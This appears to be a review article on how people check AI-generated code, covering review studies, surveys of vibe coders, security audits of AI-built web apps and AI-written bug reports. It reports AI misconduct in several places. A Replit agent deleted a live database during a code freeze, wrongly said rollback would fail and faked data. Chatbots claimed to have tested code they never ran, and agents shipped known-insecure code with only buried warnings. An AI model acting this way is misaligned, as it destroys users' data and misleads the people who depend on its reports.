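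In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed were often concerned that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. The developers had found useful ways to deal with the other serious problems they reported, such as imprecise comments from AI reviewers, but had found none for this problem.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The experts found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they didn't finish any sooner.

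### More code than anyone can read

In all these experiments, people had a few short pieces of code and enough time to read them. At work, the amount of code may matter more than the reader's skill. The translation of Bun added over a million lines in 11 days, and at its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The practitioners in the eye-tracking study had up to ten minutes to read a file of about 77 lines. A reviewer who took the full ten minutes for every 77 lines would need nearly three hours to review one minute of Claude's peak output, and about a year of full-time work to review the whole translation.

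Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, didn't try to read it all. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong, and one of them found the fault in the line that closed the channel. The project also had a language-independent test suite with a million assertions. Sumner monitored the process, read some of the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. This still took a great deal of expertise, most of it in designing the checks.

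Few companies produce code at that speed, but many have a milder version of the problem. One study followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the proposed changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

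| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these extra changes carefully, but probably not all of them.

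Even so, quality at the company did not obviously collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what human reviewers missed, or the earlier human reviews had caught fewer faults than people assumed. He and colleagues also warn that these measures can miss faults, including those nobody has noticed yet. A wrong average on a sales report, for example, wouldn't lead anyone to reverse a change until somebody questioned the number.

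## What novices and non-programmers do with the same answer

People who can't judge a chatbot's code still have to decide whether to use it. Most go by whether the program runs, the explanation sounds sensible, or the chatbot's latest message reports a fix. The shop owner with the wrong order average could have seen all three signs and still used that number to set prices.

Some people look at a faulty result and notice nothing odd. Others can tell that the program isn't working properly but can't find the cause. Still others don't know there is anything to check, perhaps because they think the chatbot has already tested its answer. Help with one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a clearer explanation might lead someone to notice a fault, but it won't enable them to fix it.

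### Substitutes for reading the code

Long before chatbots existed, people trusted programs because the programs ran. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes older research on people who build their own spreadsheets. These people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one, and just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

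Running a program is a useful check, and a non-programmer can do it as well as anyone. But it won't expose a believable wrong number unless the user already knows what the number should be.

Some people check a chatbot's code only by asking the chatbot to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such explanations can be wrong, even about code the model has just written. A clear explanation can also feel more useful than it is. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), researchers gave programmers of varying skill Python error messages that a language model had rewritten. The programmers found them more readable and less demanding than the originals, but they didn't reliably fix more of the faulty programs or fix them faster.

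A chatbot's own report of success is even weaker evidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that models rated their broken changes nearly as highly as their working ones. But a user who can't read code may have nobody else to ask. While researchers watched, one person building a website asked the agent, "Is this error important? Do we need to fix it?"

### What people report about their own habits

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding. A third were professional developers, a third novices, and a third "non-developers" with no programming training or professional experience.

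Professionals, novices and non-developers had similar opinions of the code. They tended to find it useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and they did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about quality. They differed more in how often they checked the code. About 45% of the professionals reported always checking it before using it, while a similar share of novices chose "often". Non-developers gave more of the lower answers, and they were the only group in which anyone chose "never".

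Participants also rated statements about their habits from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. These are the median answers:

| Habit | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asking the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Testing or reviewing the code carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompting again after an error instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
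| Sometimes giving up on debugging because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The differences are significant only in the last two rows. Non-developers prompted again more than professionals did, and they gave up in confusion more than either other group. So professionals use the same shortcuts as everyone else, but they have other ways to proceed when a shortcut fails.

All three groups claimed to test or review the code carefully, but they differed in how often they checked it. They may have meant different things by "carefully", such as reading every line for a professional or trying every button for a non-developer.

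The survey is entirely self-reported, and professionals know they are supposed to check. The practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study believed they had read some passages more thoroughly, but their eye movements suggested otherwise. The boundaries between the survey's groups are also unclear. Of the 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare with an earlier questionnaire, a quarter had put themselves in a different group four weeks earlier, though only one had moved between non-developer and professional. Just under half of the non-developers said they never code without AI, so some of the others can probably read a little code.

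Practice seems to matter more than professional status. People who spent more hours a week on ordinary coding checked AI-generated code more often and were less likely to prompt again instead of debugging. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for these hours and for how long and how much people had been vibe coding, group membership no longer predicted either habit. The groups still differ, because hours of ordinary coding are a large part of what makes someone a professional. But the result agrees with the evidence from experienced programmers that job title is a poor measure of skill.

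### Missing a flaw in a plain-language answer

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether non-programmers could judge a chatbot's work if the code was translated into ordinary language. The participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science.

The researchers gave a language model eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from a made-up television company. The model wrote and ran code for each one, then described its methods and results. The participants saw only these descriptions, which the researchers had corrected wherever they didn't match the code. Every answer still had at least one flaw in its approach.

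A highlighted note on each task warned the first ten participants that the AI often made mistakes, and the instructions asked them to list any shortcomings. They also had to restate each method in their own words. The three who did best would earn a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. One question asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The model tested only $1,000, which could show what would happen at that price but not whether $850 or $1,150 would do better. Only five of the ten noticed this problem, though noticing it takes no knowledge of statistics.

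Participants missed some errors in their own field. When the model looked for the cause of sudden sales peaks, it ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object. In another task, the model looked for the best levels of advertising and other factors, but considered only levels the company had already tried. Nobody suggested that the company might spend more than before. People were better at objecting to a step they could see than at noticing a missing one, which is also why missing cases are hard for experts to see.

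Virk and Liu then recruited 18 more people and showed them answers with clearly separated steps, some of which also gave two alternatives for each decision. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. The alternatives were often technical, and participants commented that the alternatives dwelt too much on method. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

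With nine or ten people in each condition, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also didn't include programmers or data analysts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better an expert would have done. It used Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old, and a current chatbot would probably test more than one price. But the study was about whether people notice flaws, and a better model doesn't make them better at that.

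The participants had an easier task than most users in one way, because somebody had made sure that the explanations were accurate. But the imaginary company made the task harder, since they might have noticed more in figures from their own.

### Noticing a problem but not finding it

Many faults are obvious to everyone, such as a blank page, a button that does nothing, or an error message. An expert can use an error message to find the line that caused it, but a non-programmer can usually only send the message back to the chatbot.

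*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines seven recordings of people vibe coding, about 16 hours in all, and 13 videos of people discussing it. One streamer without formal training in programming spent nearly five hours on a website and never opened a file. For about an hour of that time, the streamer sent 31 consecutive prompts containing only error messages. Some of the trouble involved `kwargs`, a name Python programmers often give to a function's optional named inputs. The streamer envied senior developers, who would have recognised the word.

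The same streamer had complained about the agent's errors, but also switched on a setting that let it run commands on the computer without asking permission. Chou and colleagues call this "unwilling trust". The streamer had little confidence in the agent but had no other way to make progress.

Prompting again is sometimes reasonable. An error message about a missing import contains nearly everything a chatbot needs to fix the problem, and an expert might well paste it in too. A second attempt can also succeed by luck, because a model may give a different answer to the same request. But the error message can disappear while the program stays wrong, which happened often when Nogueira and colleagues had models retry failed programs. And when a program runs but produces a wrong number, there is no message to paste.

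Chou and colleagues counted how often people repeated a request without adding any information. Two of the seven did this in around 40% of their prompts, and most of the others in fewer than 20%. One of the two was the streamer with the 31 error messages. The other was a professional programmer making a three-dimensional game, who admitted to not knowing enough about game engines to give useful instructions.

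Someone who can't find the cause may also ask for the wrong repair. The streamer's website had a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes one operation wait for the other. The streamer proposed adding delays before the program saved its data. A delay can make the error rarer without preventing it, so the program may work the next few times and fail later.

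Advice from an expert doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, examined 18 published accounts of people trying to correct a chatbot's work. One author, a non-programmer with a background in graphic design, asked developer friends to review an app. They suggested using descriptive class names, so the author passed this on and the chatbot made the change. They also said the styling was "inlined", meaning that the instructions for the app's appearance were mixed in with the rest of the code. The author couldn't tell whether this was a problem with the code or with how it had been uploaded, and so did nothing about it.

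The first piece of advice worked unchanged as an instruction to the chatbot, but the second needed interpreting, which the author lacked the skill to do. Sato found only two clear cases of people who received useful information and couldn't act on it, both from the authors' recollections, so nobody knows how common this is.

In the other case, a fault came with a working feature. A beginner asked the tool to add an email service to an app. The tool did so, but it also installed a second login system that conflicted with the existing one. The beginner couldn't see this in the code and started again from scratch, and by the end had rebuilt the app three times.

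Students have similar trouble. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) describes computing students who used Replit, an online tool for building software, to make a web app. Most of their interactions with it were for testing and debugging, and the advanced students were more likely than the beginners to work with the code itself. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student recalled letting the AI carry on and said, "I don't really know if I'm stepping further or closer to my end goal". A group in the same study couldn't give the AI all the details of a technical problem, and its answers left them with a bigger one. Students who got stuck often relied on the AI even more, because they no longer understood the code well enough to take over.

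*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by Fawzy's team, covers 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources. It calls people who can build software but can't debug it "vulnerable developers".

### Not knowing that there is something to check

A user who believes the chatbot has run the code or read the documentation has a good reason not to check the code. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such beliefs in people's conversations with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text, and it couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

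From 11,429 conversations involving Python, the researchers used language models to select likely cases and then read 754 of them. In 450, the user's request assumed an ability that the chatbot didn't have. These were the four most common assumptions:

| What the user expected | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | 221 | 25% |
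| Working out a calculation like a calculator | 85 | 26% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% |
| Producing a picture, sound or other non-text result | 62 | 63% |

In many of the other conversations, the chatbot responded as if it could run code. One user asked it to test a program if it could, and it claimed to have tested the code on another website. Another user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a suitable program and displayed supposed output, including the combination 30, 105, 248 and 6. Those do add up to 389, but 6 wasn't one of the eleven. Someone who checked only the addition would have accepted the answer.

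In a third conversation, a user supplied a link to a file of weather data, which the chatbot couldn't open. It guessed what the columns were called. The resulting code did something like this:

```python
weather = weather.drop(columns=["Formatted Date"])
by_month = weather.groupby("Month").mean()
```

The first line drops the only column that contains dates, and the second refers to a `Month` column that was never in the file. When the user reported the error, the chatbot advised checking that the data had loaded correctly and that the columns existed. An expert might have noticed that the code removed the dates just before it needed them. A user who couldn't read the code, and who believed the chatbot had seen the file, would have looked for the fault in the data.

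People seemed to learn from failures that they could see. In the records, nobody who asked for a picture or other non-text result did so again in another conversation. Of the 144 people who expected the chatbot to read something online, 18% did so more than once. A missing picture is obvious, but a summary of a page that the chatbot never opened may look fine. Other explanations are possible. For example, people who were refused may have stopped using the service. The researchers also identified people only by internet address, which is imprecise.

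Asking a chatbot to do something doesn't prove that the user believed it could, either. Some users may have been experimenting, and the anonymous records don't show which users were novices. Many of today's chatbots can search the web and run code, so the same expectations are now often correct. But this depends on the product and its settings, and a message reporting a successful test looks the same whether or not the chatbot ran the test. Severe overselling was rare in the recent coding sessions that Zhang's team searched, so such a message is better evidence than it was in 2023, but the user still can't tell from it whether the test covered the right cases.

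People can also misjudge their own ability. In 2024, Prather and colleagues described an "illusion of competence" among novice programmers. According to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), they observed that some students used AI to work faster, while those who were already struggling could find it even harder to judge their own progress and think they understood more than they did. Kabir and colleagues reported the same year that people overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The chatbots in these studies are long out of date, but *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) reports that later observations confirmed the divide between students, and that struggling students often believed they had done better than they had.

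*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how finished work can mislead people. In the experiment, 54 computing students built a small browser game, a variation on noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, while the others had an assistant that offered only short, general examples. Afterwards, the students answered questions about the code they had just submitted.

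Among students without the agent, those who scored higher on an initial web programming quiz built more accurate games. With the agent, nearly everyone did well on the game and quiz scores made no clear difference to it, but the scores still predicted how well students understood their code. A weaker student with an agent could therefore build a game as good as a stronger student's but understand it much less, and would overestimate their own ability if they judged it by the game.

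Not all of them were fooled, however. The students who used the agent reported understanding their code less well, but many still preferred it because it was quick and easy. The non-developers in Fawzy's survey were as aware as professionals that AI-generated code can have hidden problems. But people can know this in general and still see no reason to doubt the particular program they are looking at.

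### The case for using code you cannot read

Comparing non-programmers with experts can be unfair, because most non-programmers aren't choosing between their own judgement and an expert's. Virk and Liu note that business staff often have no analyst to turn to for everyday questions and make do with improvised analyses. Many other people would otherwise have no software at all. When Fawzy and colleagues asked whether vibe coding let people build things they could not have built otherwise, the median answer was 5 out of 5 among non-developers, 4 among novices and 3 among professionals. The groups differed more on this statement than on any other they rated.

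Some of these projects work out well. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one of its two authors, a primary school teacher in Romania with no software development experience, made an app. The teacher wrote a description of the app, had Google's tool build it, tested the result and got the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but the app worked in the end. Both the app and the conversation were in Romanian, so the teacher didn't need English.

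The five people in Sato's collection who began with little or no coding ability all got something that worked, at least in part. One released an app to the public, and another had a working app after the third rebuild. A third settled for a simpler web page than planned. The fourth had an app with poor code that they couldn't improve, and the fifth had prototypes that worked but were hard to repair. People whose projects failed completely may be less likely to write about them, so these cases show that success is possible but not how common it is.

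Non-programmers also know things that an expert programmer may not. The shop owner knows that a free order counts as a completed one, and a loan officer knows whether the bank's year has 360 days or 365. When code doesn't do what its user wanted, the user may be the only person who can notice. About a third of the flaws that Virk and Liu's first group found involved knowledge of marketing. The holiday example shows that people don't always apply what they know to an unfamiliar kind of analysis, but a programmer who had never worked in sales might not have thought of holidays.

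Much of what non-programmers build also does little harm if it is wrong. Checking every line of a birthday quiz, for example, would waste time even for someone who could do it. In Fawzy's survey, 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects, compared with 35% of professionals. Only 17% used it to make something for work, half the share among professionals.

Huang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that people without professional training would probably struggle to build complex software just by prompting. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so non-programmers can now get further before running into trouble. As a result, their finished programs are also more likely to handle other people's money or personal details.

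Deciding whether a project is low-stakes can take some technical knowledge. One person in Chou and colleagues' videos, who had been vibe coding for weeks, said, "I thought I was making an app, apparently, this is a website". An app on one person's phone may have a single user, while a website may be open to anyone who finds the address.

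## What follows when unchecked code is put to use

A faulty program does no harm until somebody acts on its results, uses it to store records they need, or puts it on the internet. At first, the mistake usually harms the person who accepted the code. Once the program holds other people's data, the mistake harms them too, although they had no say in whether anyone checked the code.

### Wrong numbers

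After the chatbot's one-line repair, the shop owner's code gave an average order of 50.00 on a day when the right answer was 33.33. Suppose the shop keeps 40% of its takings as profit before advertising. The owner expects to earn 20.00 on an average order, so spending 15.00 per order on advertising looks safe. The real profit is 13.33, so the shop loses an average of 1.67 per order after advertising. The owner will eventually notice the missing money, but may well blame the advertisements before suspecting the calculation, which never produced an error message.

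There don't seem to be any good figures on how often unchecked code causes harm. A leaked database has many victims and may reach the news, whereas a wrong average loses money for only one shop. The documented cases are therefore mostly dramatic and probably not typical.

Even a program's correct count can mislead people. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz examined the site and wrote in *Hacking Moltbook* that only about 17,000 people owned them. The site didn't limit registrations, so one person could add millions with a simple loop. An investor who took each agent for a separate customer would have overestimated the number of customers by a factor of about 88.

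### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who runs a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that also reversed changes to the database. An owner without programming skill could have found that page.

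The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the service had also faked data. Invented records can do more lasting damage than deleted ones because people are less likely to notice a problem in a table full of plausible names than in an empty one.

Lemkin could see the instructions in the chat and, afterwards, the missing data, but the chat didn't show that the agent could still delete the database despite those instructions. An expert might have found nothing wrong in the application's code, since the deletion came from a command the agent ran while working. But an expert would plausibly have asked why the agent had access to the live database, because developers normally work on a separate copy. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate the working copy from the live database.

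### Data open to strangers

Moltbook's founder wrote publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code". On 31 January 2026, Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code the site sends to every browser. With that key, anyone could read and change nearly everything in the database. It contained 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for the site's AI agents, as well as 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations. Some conversations included keys to accounts with other companies, such as OpenAI, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

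The visible key was not itself the fault. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service that expects applications to show this kind of key. The protection comes from rules inside the database about who may see each row. For a table of private messages, they might look like this:

```sql
alter table messages enable row level security;

create policy "Members read their own messages"
    on messages for select
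    using (owner_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line blocks ordinary visitors from the table unless a rule admits them. The rest is a rule that lets members read their own messages. If a developer writes the first line but forgets the rule, somebody complains because every inbox looks empty. But every inbox looks right when both are missing. Moltbook had no such protection, so its founder saw a website that seemed to work.

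An expert would plausibly have caught this, perhaps because a key in public code is a familiar warning sign, though a misleading one here. Someone who looked it up would have learned that this key is safe only if the database has the right rules, and would then have checked for them. A reviewer who read the code for the pages but not the database settings could easily have missed the problem.

Wiz reported the exposure that evening, and the Moltbook team closed it in four rounds over about three hours. After the second round, Wiz's researchers showed that strangers could still edit any post by editing one themselves. They then found another table with more than 29,000 email addresses. The founder could fix each flaw once somebody described it, but evidently needed outsiders to find them.

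The same kind of protection had failed a year earlier in databases behind websites made with Lovable, a service that builds applications from a written description. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-48757, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The databases' access rules were too weak, so strangers could read users' data without logging in. The websites again looked normal to their owners, and an expert would have had to inspect the rules or try to read somebody else's data to find the flaw.

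Nagli, a Wiz researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. Professionals also get settings wrong. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on checking AI-generated code before release, describes a leak involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that came entirely from packaging settings. By its account, the application code had no errors, so even a perfect review of that code would have missed the problem.

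### How common these flaws are

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for vibe-coded applications. They looked for traces left by two tools: a `.claude` folder from Claude Code, and a label in a web page that names Lovable as its author. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed tutorials and very small or very large projects.

A trace shows only that somebody used the tool, so Deng and colleagues also checked each project's history of saved changes, called commits. They counted a project as vibe-coded only if AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 projects, of which 8,695 were web applications. They confirmed that 984 of these were live on the internet and chose 200 of those at random.

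The 9,041 projects had a median size of 8,254 lines, and the median time from first to last commit was just over eight days. At the reading pace used in the estimate for Bun, one person would need about 18 hours to read a project of that size.

Two coding agents, each using two sets of security instructions, audited all 200 applications. They produced 11,150 reports of flaws, many of them duplicates. Deng and colleagues merged the duplicates and kept only the flaws they confirmed AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether a visitor's input could reach the weak point and tried a harmless attack on the live website, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently examined each one and kept the 1,186 they agreed an attacker could exploit.

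Two outside security researchers audited 20 applications to see what this process had missed, without seeing its results. They found nothing new, but with a sample this small, the process could still have missed up to about 15% of flaws.

Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, or 91%. The median among those 182 was six. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. These were the most common types:

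| Type of flaw | Applications affected | What the program fails to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64% | Check whether a visitor may see or change something |
| Injection | 54% | Stop a visitor's text from acting as an instruction |
| Authentication failure | 51.5% | Check properly who the visitor is |

Larger applications had more flaws in total, but the smallest had the most for their length. A short program isn't necessarily a safe one.

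More than half of the flaws, 55.5%, broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned and that made no visible difference to the application. Another 14.7% came from shortcuts that suited a demonstration, such as fake encryption. A further 4.2% came from unfinished jobs that nobody returned to. One live application had a login much like this, translated here into Python:

```python
def sign_in(email, password):
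    user = find_user(email)
    # TODO: check the password once the users table stores one.
    # For now, just log them in.
    log_in(user)
```

Anyone who knows a member's email address can log in as that member. The owner would see an ordinary login page that accepts the right password, and would have to try a wrong one to discover the fault. An expert would almost certainly notice the comment, or see that the function never uses `password`.

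Other flaws would be harder for an expert to spot. In one application, an agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of web addresses but left 11 older addresses without it. The new code was fine on its own, so a reviewer would have had to compare it with code the agent hadn't changed to find the fault.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure how many of these flaws criminals had used, but some of the exposure was serious. One healthcare provider's application revealed a large amount of customer information.

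The sample covers only public projects made with two tools, and private company software may differ. It shows how much of the code AI wrote, but not how skilled the person giving the instructions was. Some owners may have been professionals who chose not to read the code, so the 91% can't be taken as the failure rate of non-programmers.

Newer models don't remove the problem. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had GPT-5.6-Terra do the same job from a short, non-expert request. The flaw returned in 26% of 210 runs. The researchers looked only for the original flaw, and the model may have introduced others, so the result doesn't mean the newer model is four times as safe. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repeated the flaw in 40% of runs, but the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol did no better than Terra. Terra's rate ranged from 11% to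 46% depending on how the request was worded.

Across all versions of the experiment, the original flaw came back in 434 runs. In 90 of those, the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a code comment instead of fixing the flaw. A non-programmer could act on a plain warning in the chat but would not see one that was only in the code.

### Comparisons with human-written code

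People write insecure code too. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* cites research by Checkmarx, a security company, in which 75% of firms admitted to sometimes or frequently deploying code they know is vulnerable. So the 91% figure needs a baseline for code written by people, which Deng and colleagues don't have. They list much lower rates from OWASP, an organisation that classifies web security problems, but caution against a direct comparison because the figures differ in scope and method.

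For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish records of their work with coding agents. An automatic scanner checked the code before and after each commit and counted new security warnings. Code that was at least 99% agent-written had about 3.8 times as many new warnings per line as code that people had written themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents had written together.

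Code with mixed authorship was therefore only slightly worse than human code. This fits the idea that leaving everything to a chatbot is more dangerous than using one for part of the work. But the programmers weren't assigned to these ways of working, and they may have preferred vibe coding for jobs such as new websites, where there are more chances to make security mistakes. A scanner's warnings also include false alarms, and the participants were early adopters who may not be typical.

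Counts of published flaws are much smaller. Security flaws reported in published software often receive an entry in a public list called CVE. Researchers at Georgia Tech search this list for flaws that AI-written code caused. They start from the commit that repaired a flaw, trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, and check that commit for the signature of an AI tool. A language model then judges whether the commit caused the flaw.

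Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 such entries between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical in severity. That is less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories the researchers scanned. But they could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and many AI tools leave no signature. The method also can't cover closed-source code, which includes the code behind many private websites.

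Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register that the count, then 74, was a lower bound and not a ratio (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, a program that has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. Most traces of AI were gone from its history, so the team could confidently confirm only about 20 cases.

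Signatures can also mislead in the other direction. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of agents' role in repairing published flaws, notes that authors declare this information themselves and that a tool's name may match a person's. The wider use of agents for repairs is another reason not to treat every AI signature in a project's history as a sign of damage.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More people were also using the tools in those months. These numbers can't show whether AI-written code was becoming less safe without a measure of how much of it was in use.

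There is reasonably good evidence that vibe-coded software is less secure, since even the more cautious comparison shows several times as many warnings per line. The evidence against chatbot code in general is much weaker, and the company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious drop in quality.

### Less time before somebody finds a flaw

A security hole in an obscure website used to be fairly safe because few people had a reason to look for it, but that is changing. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, describe attackers who use AI agents to search for weaknesses. These agents work quickly and exhaustively, and open models keep the cost low.

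The weaknesses are not new, but the UK cyber agency warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is an address through which programs request data from each other, like the one that exposed Moltbook's records.

The shift is very recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* had reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The November warning also concerns attackers' methods and doesn't single out code from chatbots. The warning matters for vibe coding because these tools easily find the flaws that Deng and colleagues found so often.

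Getting a website working first and having an expert look at it later is therefore riskier than it was a year ago. At least two researchers independently found and reported Moltbook's exposure while the site was still new, and a criminal could have found it just as easily. Having few visitors no longer keeps a small website safe, because automated searches take so little effort that attackers don't have to choose targets carefully.

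### The cost to maintainers

Some people send a chatbot's unchecked answers to strangers, who then have to check them. This happened on a large scale to curl, a free tool that many other programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a few other maintainers decide what goes into it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. According to Pinggy, a software company, it paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws.

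In 2025, the maintainers began to receive large numbers of worthless reports written with AI. Sending one took little effort, and the sender lost nothing if it was wrong. But a maintainer can't safely ignore a report of a security hole, and may have to read a lot of code to confirm that the hole doesn't exist. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes seven submissions within sixteen hours in January 2026. Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive.

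The audit by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of how much work unchecked reports can create for the people who receive them. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 candidate flaws, and their own later checks ruled out 939. If someone had sent the applications' owners the whole list without those checks, the owners would have had to work out which 1,186 flaws were real.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports to curl had stopped and that the project was now getting more reports of higher quality. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, 15 to 16% of the reports were confirmed as flaws, although nearly all showed signs of AI. People from dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same trend in a poll.

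*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg acknowledged that AI tools sometimes find flaws that other tools miss. Each real report helps curl's users because it lets the maintainers fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. Many of these flaws are presumably in code that people wrote, since curl is nearly thirty years old.

The maintainers still have to read the reports. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 security flaws in 2026, a record for the project. If 15 to 16% of reports are confirmed, that would mean more than 300 reports, with five or six false alarms for every real flaw.

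## Checks for someone who cannot judge the code

Someone who can't read code can still catch many faults in a chatbot's code. The easy checks mostly show whether a program gives the right answers. Finding security holes and bad design usually takes a scanner, another model or an expert. Asking the chatbot to explain its code is easy, but it is a weak check. Virk and Liu cite research in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice even when the explanations were wrong.

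### Examples with known answers

The easiest useful check is to write down what the program should do, with a few examples worked out by hand, before asking for any code. For the shop, one example, `[40, 60, 0, None]` giving 33.33, would have exposed both faulty versions of the code. Good examples often come from records somebody has already checked, such as last month's invoices. Each important rule should have its own example.

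Even scientists rarely report comparing the code's output with an earlier result. Only 7.5% of the accounts in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* mentioned doing this, while about 53% mentioned running the code.

One reason may be that people find it hard to think of enough examples. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that suggests them. A model writes several candidate programs and several possible tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, picks the test that splits the programs most evenly, and has the user confirm or reject its expected answer. For the shop, the question might be whether `[40, 60, 0]` should give 33.33. If the owner says yes, TiCoder discards every program that gives a different answer. An even split halves the list, so four such questions can reduce 16 candidates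 to one.

In an experiment with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge the code correctly, and they found the work less demanding. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger test in which the answers came from a correct solution instead of a user. Within five questions, the share of problems solved by the first suggestion rose by about 46 percentage points on average. The models were much weaker than today's, and a real user will sometimes give a wrong answer. Everyone in the experiment was a programmer, but judging whether an example is right depends more on knowing the job than on knowing code.

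TiCoder's questions cover cases on which the candidate programs disagree. If all the programs leave out free orders, the omission won't prompt a question, so the user still has to supply examples of the unusual cases.

### Awkward inputs

After a program passes ordinary examples, the user can try to break it with inputs such as an empty list, a single item, a repeated item, a zero, a missing value or text in place of a number. The list 3, 5, 3 exposes the faulty duplicate checker, and a price of `12,50` exposes the calculation that hid its errors.

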